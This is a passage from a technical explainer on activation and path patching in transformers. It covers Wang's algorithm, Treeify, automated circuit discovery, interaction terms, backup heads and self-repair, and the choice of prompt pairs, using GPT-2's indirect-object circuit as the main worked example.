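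If there is no recanting witness, that assumption is enough to identify the effect from experiments. The corresponding question about painkillers can be answered because the headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so they need only one value.

Recanting witnesses occur throughout transformers because, as Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out, the residual stream carries information around every component a researcher might patch. An earlier head's output can reach the model's output both through the patched component and around it, so even ordinary activation patching gives the earlier head two values at once. This would prevent researchers from identifying the effect in people, but in a network they can store both values and choose which one each later component reads.

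### Wang's algorithm

Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to find out how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object in sentences about Mary and John. They used these sentences as clean prompts. Their corrupted prompts had the same structure but used three unrelated names, with none repeated.

The sender is an attention head. The receiver is either the final residual stream or one of the three inputs of a later head, its query, keys or values. The match between the query at one position and the keys at earlier positions determines how strongly the head attends to each of them, and the values supply the information it copies. The algorithm has five steps:

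1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and store those activations too.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again. Give the sender its corrupted output and freeze every other head at its clean output, but recompute the MLPs and the layer norms, which rescale the stream before a component reads it.
4. During this third run, record the input that the receiver would get.
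5. Run the clean prompt once more with the sender back at its clean output. Overwrite the receiver's input with the recorded one, and compute everything after it as usual.

The drop in the logit difference between the clean run and the last run measures the connection from sender to receiver. Freezing the other heads in the third run prevents the sender from influencing the receiver through them. It also prevents later heads from responding to the receiver, so the method needs another run. If the receiver is the final residual stream, no heads come after it, and the third run is enough.

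In the small example, the algorithm starts with *H* = 1 and *y* = 5. The third run sets *H* to 0 and records the resulting value of *R*, which is 0. In the last run, *y* receives *H* = 1 directly but *R* is held at 0, so *y* is 1. Patching the route through *R* therefore lowers *y* by 4, twice the increase found by starting from the baseline.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, averaging over more than 200 prompt pairs at each stage. The average clean logit difference was 3.56. With the final stream as receiver, patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 greatly reduced this difference. The researchers called these name mover heads because they attend to the name Mary and copy it. Patching two other heads greatly increased the difference, which means these two normally work against the right answer.

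The researchers then made the name movers' queries the receiver and found four heads in layers 7 and 8. When they patched all four connections, the name movers attended more to John, the repeated name. Next, they made these four heads' values the receiver and found four earlier heads that detect the repetition. Activation patching alone could have shown that the heads in layers 7 and 8 matter, but not that they act by changing where the name movers attend.

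### Copying the shared nodes

Wang's algorithm tests connections between senders and receivers. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised it to any set of complete routes from input to output. Their main step, Treeify, copies every node that feeds more than one other node, so that each of those nodes gets its own copy. They repeat this until every route starts from its own copy of the input.

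Their example is a network with two layers, *f₀* and *f₁*, and a residual stream. After the first layer, the stream is *f₀(x) + x*. The second layer reads this and adds its own output, so the network computes

*f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x*.

The input *x* appears four times, once for each route. Numbering the copies gives

*f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀*.

If all four copies of the input are equal, the result is the same as the original network's. To test the route that passes through both layers, a researcher changes only *x₃*. The first layer then produces two values, one that goes to the second layer and one that goes straight to the network's output. In the earlier example, Treeify would make two copies of *H*, one for *R* and one for *y*.

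A hypothesis in this framework is a list of routes that are supposed to matter. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues run the original input through those routes and a different input through all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the output should not change. They note that, for a model without randomness, the patched output is exactly the quantity in Pearl's definition of a path-specific effect.

Treeify also resembles the separable effects approach. Each copy of the prompt acts like a separate component of the treatment, except that a programmer can create it instead of assuming that it exists. This comparison is an inference from the two definitions. Copying can also isolate effects that splitting the treatment cannot, because the programmer can copy a recanting witness too. Avin and colleagues show that without a recanting witness, every path-specific effect is equivalent to one that blocks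 only connections leaving the treatment itself. Giving different values to the parts of the treatment would therefore be enough only when there is no witness. For example, no division of AZT into ingredients could let a patient have pneumonia as far as survival is concerned but not as far as antibiotics are concerned. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) also finds that methods based on interventions on parts of the treatment remain closely linked to methods based on nested counterfactuals, except when there is a recanting witness.

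### A test of induction heads

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used their method to test a well-known explanation of how transformers repeat text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 predicts "athan". In the standard account, a head in an early layer marks "athan" as the token that came after "N". At the second "N", a later head, called an induction head, attends to the token with this mark and copies it.

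The experiment used a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs, run on the first 300 tokens of 100,000 texts outside its training data. Two heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads. The first hypothesis was that these heads need only three kinds of information: the current token for the query, the mark from the early head for the keys, and the token to be copied for the values. To test this, every other route into the two heads carried activations from a randomly chosen text.

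The score compares the average change in the model's loss on each token with the change when *all* routes through the two heads carry the other text. It is 100% if the loss on every token stays the same, and 0% if the hypothesis does no better than treating the two heads as irrelevant. The researchers added routes in stages:

| Routes that keep the original text | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 28.2% |
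| Plus the same tokens as processed by the other first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Plus a match on up to three recent tokens instead of one | 55.2% |
| Plus routes that let one head favour words likely to recur | 73.5% |

The standard account therefore leaves out most of what these two heads contribute on ordinary text. The last addition came from examining individual tokens on which the patched model did badly. One head also seemed to increase the probability of names and other words because they had appeared earlier, regardless of what came just before them.

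These scores apply to one small model, and the paper's figures don't entirely agree. For the third hypothesis, the paper also reports an average unexplained change of 0.244 against a baseline of 0.432, which would give a score of about 44% rather than 55%. The improvement from the first hypothesis to the last is much larger than this discrepancy.

### Choices that change the answer

Two researchers can patch the same connection from *H* to *R* and get different results, for example because they freeze different components. Suppose that a third head *Q* copies *H*, that *R = 2H + Q*, and that the patch changes *H* from 0 to 1. If the researcher freezes *Q* at its baseline value of 0, *R* rises by 2. If the researcher recomputes *Q*, *R* rises by 3, because the result also includes the path through *Q*. Wang and colleagues froze all other heads. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) formally defines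 path patching with separate sets of sender, receiver and frozen variables, and notes that simpler path-patching experiments freeze nothing.

MLPs can also be either frozen or recomputed. Wang and colleagues recomputed them, so a path from one head to another counts as one direct connection even if it passes through several MLPs. If they had frozen the MLPs too, the measured connection would include only what the second head reads directly from the residual stream. Recomputing the MLPs kept the circuit small enough to describe in terms of heads, but it left some of the computation unexplained. Removing all of the MLPs after the first layer made the model unable to do the task, although removing any single one did little harm.

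As with whole components, the result depends on the starting run. In the small example, patching the direct connection into the baseline run raises the output by 1, and patching the route through *R* raises it by 2. Resetting them in the treatment run lowers the output by 3 and 4, respectively, because each reset also removes the product.

The result also depends on what replaces the original input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 short prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", where the next token is usually a number. The model gave numbers a probability of 88.1%. When they added random noise to the input of all routes through one head in layer 5, this fell to 82.5%. When they used a different number instead of noise, it was 88.0%. They suggest that the head helps the model recognise that a number comes before the hyphen. If so, swapping one number for another would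 not change the head's contribution.

When several routes carry replacement values, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend taking all the values from the same replacement prompt rather than using a different prompt for each route. If three components compute the same quantity and the model averages them, a shared prompt gives the average a value that some real prompt would produce, whereas three different prompts may give it a value that no real prompt would. With a shared prompt, two routes that cancel each other also count as unimportant together, even though each would matter if tested alone.

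The number of routes in a residual network grows exponentially with depth, since a route can pass through or skip each layer. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections if each head's query, key and value inputs count separately. Even at a single token position, it has about 2.7 × 10²² complete routes. Nobody can test each of these, but researchers can treat large groups of them alike in a hypothesis, and when routes share a replacement prompt, the software can compute repeated parts once and reuse them. Patching one connection also tests a group, because it covers every route that enters the sender, crosses that connection and leaves the receiver.

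### Automated searches over connections

Most automated methods therefore score individual connections, called edges, instead of complete routes. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, applies path patching directly. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes, ACDC starts at the output and works backwards. It patches each edge and removes it if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. Otherwise, it keeps the edge and moves on to those further upstream. Removed edges stay removed while ACDC tests the others, so the order of testing can affect the result.

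*Anatomy of an Idiom* (2025) adapts this procedure to phrases whose meaning doesn't follow from their words. It replaces as many activations as possible with those from an altered phrase and keeps the components needed to preserve the figurative meaning. The test compares representations in a middle layer instead of the final logits.

ACDC needs a separate patched run for each edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies attribution patching to edges, taking the gradient with respect to the receiver's input, and needs only the same three passes through the model (*Locate, Steer, and Improve*, 2026). In the small example, gradients at the baseline give 1 for the direct connection and 2 for the route through *R*, so they miss the same effect of 2 that the patched runs miss. The researcher ranks the edges and usually keeps the smallest top-ranked set that reproduces at least 80% of the model's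 behaviour on new prompts (*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, 2026).

Patching fewer heads also saves time. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) first discards heads that look unimportant from their weights and activations, partly by comparing the clean and corrupted prompts, and then runs path patching on the rest. Across four models with up to seven billion parameters, the first step cut the number of heads to search by 56% on average, and the whole procedure ran 60% to 93% faster than ordinary path patching. However, path patching can't recover a head that the first step has discarded. In tests on GPT-2 small, the version of the first step that compares prompts kept about 86% of the heads that full path patching had found. To reduce such losses, Andersen and colleagues keep any head that either of two versions selects. Their method covers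 only attention heads, so it can't find a circuit's MLPs.

A 2025 competition compared several edge-level methods on the same tasks. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report a score that combines results for nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model. It measures how strongly the circuits favour the correct answer, relative to the full model. Higher is better, and scores can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out parts that work against the answer. On the Mary-and-John task, the scores were:

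| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each edge | 2.30 | 1.21 |
| EAP, one gradient | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| EAP with integrated gradients over inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Average of four approximate methods | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Isolating Path Effects, complete routes | 2.24 | 0.35 |

Exact patching was much better than the single-gradient method, but the average of approximate methods beat it on both models. This can happen because exact patching gives the correct effect of changing one edge while the others stay as they are. Isolating a circuit removes thousands of edges at once, and their separate effects need not add up to their combined effect.

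Isolating Path Effects scores individual routes from input to output, which is closer to Goldowsky-Dill's version of path patching than to edge patching. It did well on GPT-2 small and poorly on Qwen-2.5. In another entry, an edge's estimated effect could be positive on some prompts and negative on others in the same task. That entry's method discarded edges whose effects had an unstable sign across resamples of the data, and Arad and colleagues suggest that this helped its circuits behave more like the full model.

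## What happens when components interact?

The separate effects of a network's components may not sum to their combined effect, because the effect of one can depend on the state of the others. In the toy network *y = x + 3m + xm*, noising the mediator gave an effect of 8 and denoising it gave 6. The difference of 2 came from the product *xm*. In a June 2026 preprint, Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that such interactions have been present in every patching study and explain why standard methods miss components known to matter.

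### The interaction term

The interaction term is the result of noising minus the result of denoising, so the same four runs supply it:

*interaction = [Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'))] − [Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')]*

The total effect is the total indirect effect plus the pure direct effect. Since the total indirect effect is the pure indirect effect plus the interaction term,

*total effect = pure indirect effect + pure direct effect + interaction term.*

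For the toy network, this is 9 = 6 + 1 + 2. Regrouping the four outcomes shows that the term also equals the total direct effect minus the pure direct effect. It therefore belongs to both the mediator and the rest of the model, and assigning it to either one is a choice.

Two one-line networks show how far noising and denoising can disagree. Let *h* be the mediator's output and *r* be everything that bypasses the mediator. Both equal 1 under the clean prompt and 0 under the corrupted prompt.

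| | max(0, *r + h* − 1) | min(1, *r + h*) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run (*r* = 1, *h* = 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted run (*r* = 0, *h* = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Noising run (*r* = 1, *h* = 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising run (*r* = 0, *h* = 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Total indirect effect (noising) | 1 | 0 |
| Pure indirect effect (denoising) | 0 | 1 |
| Pure direct effect | 0 | 1 |
| Interaction term | 1 | −1 |

The first network is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Corrupting *h* alone switches it off, but restoring *h* alone does nothing. The second is an OR gate, which outputs 1 if either input is 1. Restoring *h* alone switches it on, but corrupting *h* alone does nothing because *r* keeps it on. Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda use such gates in their guide *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) to show that noising finds both inputs of an AND gate and denoising finds both inputs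 of an OR gate.

Automated searches can also go wrong because each test changes the conditions for the next. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a search that uses denoising on an AND gate with inputs *A* and *B*. The search first restores *A*, which doesn't change the output, so it drops *A* from the circuit but leaves it restored. Restoring *B* then switches the gate on, so the search keeps only *B*. If it had started with *B*, it would have kept only *A*.

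OR gates cause a corresponding problem for searches that ablate components. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced ACDC, tests this on a one-layer transformer with two heads, either of which is enough to produce the output. None of the three search methods it tests, including ACDC, found both heads.

### When the term is small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derive what determines the size of the interaction. Let *δ_M* be the change in the mediator's output between the two prompts, *M(a) − M(a')*, and *δ_B* the change in everything that reaches the residual stream without passing through the mediator. Let *Ψ* be the outcome as a function of the stream just after the mediator adds its output. The four runs evaluate *Ψ* at the corrupted stream and at that stream plus *δ_M*, *δ_B* or both, which together form the corners of a parallelogram.

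Denoising moves the stream by *δ_M* with the bypass corrupted, and noising reverses the same move with the bypass clean. The two results differ only if the slope of *Ψ* along *δ_M* changes as the bypass moves along *δ_B*. A change in slope is a second derivative, and adding these changes up over the parallelogram gives

*interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B*,

where *H̄* is the matrix of second derivatives of *Ψ* (the Hessian), averaged over the parallelogram. It follows that

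*|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ‖*,

which is the length of one change times the length of the other times the greatest curvature anywhere on the parallelogram. In the toy network, the second derivative with respect to *x* and *m* is 1 everywhere and the two changes are 1 and 2, so the formula gives 2, as the four runs did.

The formula requires a smooth *Ψ*. The softmax, layer norm and GPT-2's activation function are smooth, but the AND and OR examples have sharp bends, so only the four-run definition applies to them.

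The interaction is zero if changing the prompt leaves either the mediator or the bypass unchanged. It is also zero if their effects on the outcome add, for example because *Ψ* is a linear function plus a constant over the parallelogram. A zero does not prove that either condition holds, since positive and negative curvature can cancel in the average. The greatest curvature is hard to compute for a real model, so the bound is more useful for explaining a small interaction than for ruling out a large one. Measuring the interaction directly takes only four runs.

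To test how the interaction depends on distance, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the activations of six heads in GPT-2 small from their clean values to their corrupted ones. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance, as the formula predicts when the average curvature changes little along the way.

They also ranked the heads of several models by each effect and computed the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

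| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a singular or plural verb | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Completing "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Naming the indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Naming the indirect object | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Completing with a later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the verb task the two prompts differ by a single word, so small changes in activation may explain the near-perfect agreement. The tasks also differ in other ways, so a comparison within one task is better. In the indirect-object task, swapping the two names in the prompts instead of using unrelated names raised the correlation for GPT-2 small from 0.509 to 0.919.

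The interaction is usually absent from transformers made with Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into transformer weights. Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. In 99 of 129 such programs, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every mediator and input pair tested. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. Researchers test circuit-finding methods on these programs because they know the correct circuit, but success there is weak evidence that a method can handle interactions in a trained model.

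### The heads that name the indirect object

Vaidyanathan and colleagues used the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small as their main case study, again with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. They measured both indirect effects for all 144 heads on 1,000 prompt pairs. Wang and colleagues had already sorted 26 of these heads into seven groups by hand. The table shows one head from each group, where L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

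| Group (number of heads) | Role | Example | Pure indirect | Total indirect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers (3) | copy "Mary" to the output | L9H9 | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| Backup name movers (8) | contribute more when the name movers are ablated | L10H10 | 0.481 | 0.113 | −0.368 |
| Negative name movers (2) | push against the right answer | L10H7 | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |
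| S-inhibition heads (4) | steer the name movers away from "John" | L8H6 | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
| Induction heads (4) | help detect that "John" is repeated | L5H5 | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| Duplicate token heads (3) | detect that "John" is repeated | L3H0 | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| Previous token heads (2) | supply information to the induction heads | L4H11 | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 |

L9H9 has the largest pure indirect effect of any head. It adds "Mary" to the residual stream more or less directly, which raises the logit difference even when the prompt doesn't mention Mary. Corrupting L9H9 in the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, so it ranks twelfth by total indirect effect. Another name mover, L9H6, ranks second by pure indirect effect (1.085) but third from last by total indirect effect (−0.473), which means that corrupting it raised the logit difference on average.

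L8H6 shows the opposite pattern, ranking first by noising and 133rd by denoising. It carries information about which name to avoid, which helps only when the prompt contains Mary and John and the name movers must select one. Putting its clean output into a prompt with three unrelated names doesn't help, because neither Mary nor John is there to select.

Neither ranking recovers the whole circuit. By the paper's ranks, the 26 heads with the highest total indirect effect (noising) include 19 of the circuit's 26 heads, and the 26 with the highest pure indirect effect (denoising) include 14. The noising list misses four of the eight backup heads, and the denoising list misses eight of the nine heads that help detect the repetition. Together, the lists include 23 of the circuit's heads. The other three have large negative effects by both measures, so ranking heads by the absolute size of their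 effects should find them too.

The pure indirect effect varied widely across prompts, and for 22 of the 26 heads its standard deviation was larger than its average. The evidence linking the sign of the interaction to a head's role also comes from one well-studied circuit whose groups were known in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that other models and tasks may not divide so neatly into groups.

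### Which run is the reference?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the pure indirect effect as the part that flows only through the component, and noising as measuring that part plus an interaction. The interaction sounds like contamination here because the description takes the corrupted run as the reference.

In their definition of a path-specific effect, all blocked routes carry the reference run's values. If the clean run is the reference, the routes around the mediator carry clean values while the mediator changes from clean to corrupted. The effect of this change is *Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a)*, which is the noising result with its sign reversed. Noising therefore isolates the route through the mediator as completely as denoising does, but it starts from the clean run instead of the corrupted one. With the clean run as reference, denoising differs from the path-specific effect by an interaction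 term. They do not draw this conclusion, although it follows from their definition.

Whether the interaction is an error therefore depends on the question. A researcher should report 0.294 to show how much the working model would lose if L9H9 received the wrong input, and 2.575 to show how much L9H9 could restore alone in a corrupted run. Neither number measures the importance of L9H9 in general. Vaidyanathan and colleagues come close to this view in their discussion, where they advise researchers to study the interaction instead of trying to eliminate it.

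### Patching several components at once

Most studies then ablate whole sets of components, whose individual scores do not capture the interactions among them. For two groups *A* and *B*, the cross-interaction is the loss from noising both, minus the loss from noising *A* alone, minus the loss from noising *B* alone. It is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the two inputs of the AND gate and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for those of the OR gate. The single-mediator interaction term has the opposite signs. In these gates, a negative cross-interaction means that both inputs are required, and a positive one means that either input is enough.

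A larger set of components has a separate interaction term for every subset of two or more, which makes about 67 million terms for 26 heads. One further run, with the whole set noised, gives the sum of these terms. Finding out which subsets contribute to that sum can require a run for each subset.

The indirect-object circuit has a large cross-interaction with the rest of the model:

| Heads ablated with corrupted activations | Average fall in the logit difference |
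|---|---|
| 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

If the effects were additive, ablating all the heads would lower the logit difference by 6.19. The cross-interaction is about −2.5, and ablating all the heads lowers the logit difference less than ablating the circuit alone, both on average and on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but lower it by about 1.1 when the circuit is ablated.

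Interactions between components affect how we should read faithfulness scores. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the gap between the full model's logit difference and the circuit's, with everything outside the circuit ablated. That gap, here 1.44, is the total indirect effect of the 118 heads outside the circuit as a group. It includes every interaction among them, so we cannot calculate it by adding up their individual scores. A circuit can therefore be unfaithful even if each head left out of it had no measurable effect when tested alone.

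The score also measures the effect of the outside heads only while the circuit is intact. If we take the 3.68 as the whole effect, the circuit preserves 61% of it when everything else is ablated, but ablating the circuit removes 129% of it. Both percentages are correct for the same circuit and prompts, and the difference between them is the cross-interaction.

Smaller groups can show where an interaction comes from, but its sign alone is not enough to explain it. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with an induction, duplicate token or previous token head have a negative cross-interaction, which is consistent with a chain in which the S-inhibition heads need information from the earlier heads. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover have a positive cross-interaction, but these heads are not substitutes for each other. Ablating L8H6 reduced the harm done by L10H7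 from 1.25 to 0.62 because part of that harm depends on information from L8H6.

The same analysis found overlapping functions in the year-completion task, where nobody had looked for them by ablating groups of components. Ablating the MLP in layer 1 of GPT-2 small lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating the MLP in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of the two separate effects, 0.891.

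### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by ablating the three name movers and looking for heads that then had a larger direct effect on the answer. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the backups compensate. Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backups' combined contribution to the logits rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers while holding the backups at their normal outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so the backups' response does offset some of the loss.

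Researchers call this self-repair. A noising result is still correct, since the loss to the model really is small, but a small loss is poor evidence that a component was doing little.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. Using prompts that asked for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, they measured each layer's importance in two ways. The first was the layer's direct contribution, the amount its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer without passing through later layers. The second was the fall in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

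The researchers expected ablating a layer to do at least as much damage as losing its direct contribution, because ablation can also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, it did less. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, and several late MLPs that had been lowering the top answer's score lowered it by less. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages it to develop spare capacity.

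Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same behaviour in single heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair. Across one million tokens in Pythia-1B, and in several other models, they found self-repair for many heads in later layers. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

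Part of the repair comes from how the model scales the residual stream, not from a backup component. Before computing the logits, the model divides the stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head that points the same way as the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the logits. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for 30% of the repair of direct effects. Another part comes from a small number of MLP neurons that normally erase some of a head's output and erase less when the head is removed. Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

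Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a backup is already responding to the component it backs up in the normal run, rather than switching on when something fails. In their view, an ablation only changes the signal the backup responds to.

They tested this in four chat models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried a little over half of the verdict. They set the core to a series of doses, *λ*, where 1 is its normal value, −1 is its value on the opposite statement and 0 is halfway between. At each dose they measured how much a later unit *r* contributed to the verdict. A dormant backup would stay at its resting level until the core's signal was weak enough, and then rise. The contributions instead roughly followed a straight line,

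*E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ*.

The slope *γ_r* measures the interaction between the unit and the core. It was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units tested. In 52 of these it was negative, meaning the unit's effect favoured the verdict more as the core's signal weakened. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at two doses in between, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model. On the indirect-object task, seven of the ten heads the method could test followed a line, all with negative slopes.

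This account fits L11H2, one of the documented backups. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' runs, its total indirect effect was −0.36 in the intact model and 0.24 after they ablated the name movers, so it was already active before the ablation, and its effect then changed sign. But the evidence for a general law is limited. Ahmad and colleagues studied mainly one task at one token position, chose the units because their weights favoured words related to truth or falsehood, and note that other smooth curves might fit as well as a line. They also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier estimate of 30%, because swapping a neuron's value for its opposite may not shorten the residual stream the way removing a head does.

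*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also finds a gradual response when ten retrieval heads are removed from Pythia-410M one at a time. As more heads were removed, the backup response grew, and other heads' suppression of copied tokens weakened until it had almost disappeared at the tenth removal. A second test cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads. This did not reproduce the backup response, so the backups must depend on signals that reach them by other routes.

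Gong and colleagues use the growth in a head's effect to search for backups. Their method ablates each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen primary set, and ranks heads by how much the second effect exceeds the first. With the three name movers as the primary set, a randomly chosen documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed sets of three other heads whose removal did similar damage, their method's figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance.

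The comparison favours their method to some extent, because Wang and colleagues had also chosen the eight backups by removing the name movers. Only four of the eight behave like name movers, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the name movers hardly changed the individual effects of three of these four. On other sets of heads, Gong and colleagues' score agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also needs a primary set, so it can't find a backup for a component that nobody has identified.

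### Effects with more than one sufficient cause

Philosophers discussed this difficulty, which they call overdetermination, before it became a practical problem in neural networks. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies one example to interpretability. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so a test that removes one cause at a time finds that neither throw mattered. The OR gate has the same structure. A neuron whose output levels off can also produce overdetermination, since a second input adds almost nothing once the first has pushed the neuron to its limit.

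Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. Philosophers call this preemption, and Mueller classes backup heads as a case of it. He says that ablation would find the first cause but miss the backup. This holds in practice because backups compensate only partly, so the model still loses some performance when the first cause is ablated. If a backup compensated fully, ablating either one alone would have no effect, and ablation would miss both.

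Mueller points out that researchers had not yet shown exact, simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components that do similar work usually each make a measurable contribution, such as L9H9's 0.294. But researchers often discard components whose effects fall below a threshold, so they can leave a partly redundant component out of the circuit just as they would a fully redundant one.

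He recommends testing components in both directions, by ablating them when they are active and by activating them when they are not. This finds both inputs of a single AND or OR gate, but it can fail when the two are combined. In an invented network with four components,

*y = min(1, max(0, A + B − 1) + max(0, C + D − 1))*,

the output is 1 if *A* and *B* are both 1 or if *C* and *D* are both 1. All four are 1 under the clean prompt and 0 under the corrupted prompt. Noising *A* changes nothing because *C* and *D* are enough. Denoising *A* changes nothing because *B* is still 0. The same is true of the other three, so each component has a pure indirect effect of 0, a total indirect effect of 0 and an interaction term of 0, although together they determine the output completely.

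Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that measuring interactions can show when it is safe to skip a search over combinations. In this network, someone relying on the interaction terms of single components would wrongly conclude that it is safe. Noising *A* and *C* together switches the output off, so testing pairs would reveal the structure. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, which is a manageable number to test. If the network had three sufficient pairs instead of two, the search would have to test triples, and GPT-2 small has 487,344 of them. A search that leaves discarded components ablated takes much less compute. It would discard *A* and *B*, find that *C* and *D* had become necessary, and return those two as the circuit. If it had tested *C* and *D* first, it would have returned *A* and *B*.

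## Which assumptions remain when every run is possible?

For a fixed prompt pair in a deterministic network, a researcher doesn't need cross-world independence or the other assumptions behind the mediation formula. She still has to choose the prompts, the mediator, the replacement value and the output metric. Each choice changes the quantity she computes, so even an exact result from a patched run may not be the effect she wanted to measure.

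| Assumption | With full access to the network |
|---|---|
| Cross-world independence holds | Not needed for a fixed prompt pair |
| Mediator and outcome have no unmeasured common cause | Not needed, because the researcher sets the mediator |
| The two prompts differ only in the property studied | Partly testable with other prompt pairs |
| The patched variable is one the network uses | Partly testable by patching the whole state |
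| The network treats the patched state like an ordinary one | Partly testable by comparing it with ordinary states |
| The replacement value fits the question | Remains a choice |
| The tested prompts represent the intended ones | Remains |
| The output metric captures the behaviour | Remains a choice, but alternatives are cheap to compute |

### The prompt pair

Patching traces only the difference between two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can find components that respond to the person, but not components that encode that the answer should be a country, because a country completes both prompts.

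We can corrupt the Mary-and-John sentence in several ways. The clean prompt contains the names Mary, John and John, in that order. The table's last column gives the total effect we would expect on the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". We assume a clean difference of 3.5, the average reported in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), and equal logits for the two names when neither is repeated.

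| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | Expected total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, Mary | which name is repeated, and so the answer | 7 |
| John, Mary, John | the order of the first two names | 0 |
| Mary, John, Alice | whether any name is repeated | 3.5 |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | all the names, and whether any is repeated | 3.5 |

If a head signals only that some name is repeated, its measured effect depends on the corrupted prompt. When that prompt is Mary, John, Mary, the head's output is the same in both runs, so every effect through it is zero. With three new names, none repeated, its output changes, and the same head may prove essential. Both results are correct, so the claim that the head "does not matter" is incomplete unless the corrupted prompt is given.

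A prompt pair with a total effect of zero can still be useful. When the first two names trade places, the model predicts "Mary" either way, but the signal to its name movers must mark a different position to avoid. Makelov and colleagues copied the whole residual stream at the last token, just after layer 8, from one order to the other. The logit difference fell by 123.6% on average, so the average patched run favoured John. The indirect effect through the stream is larger than the clean logit difference, and an opposite direct effect cancels it in ordinary runs.

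*How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends making small changes to the prompt when searching for components, because small changes narrow down what each component tracks. It recommends confirming a circuit with prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

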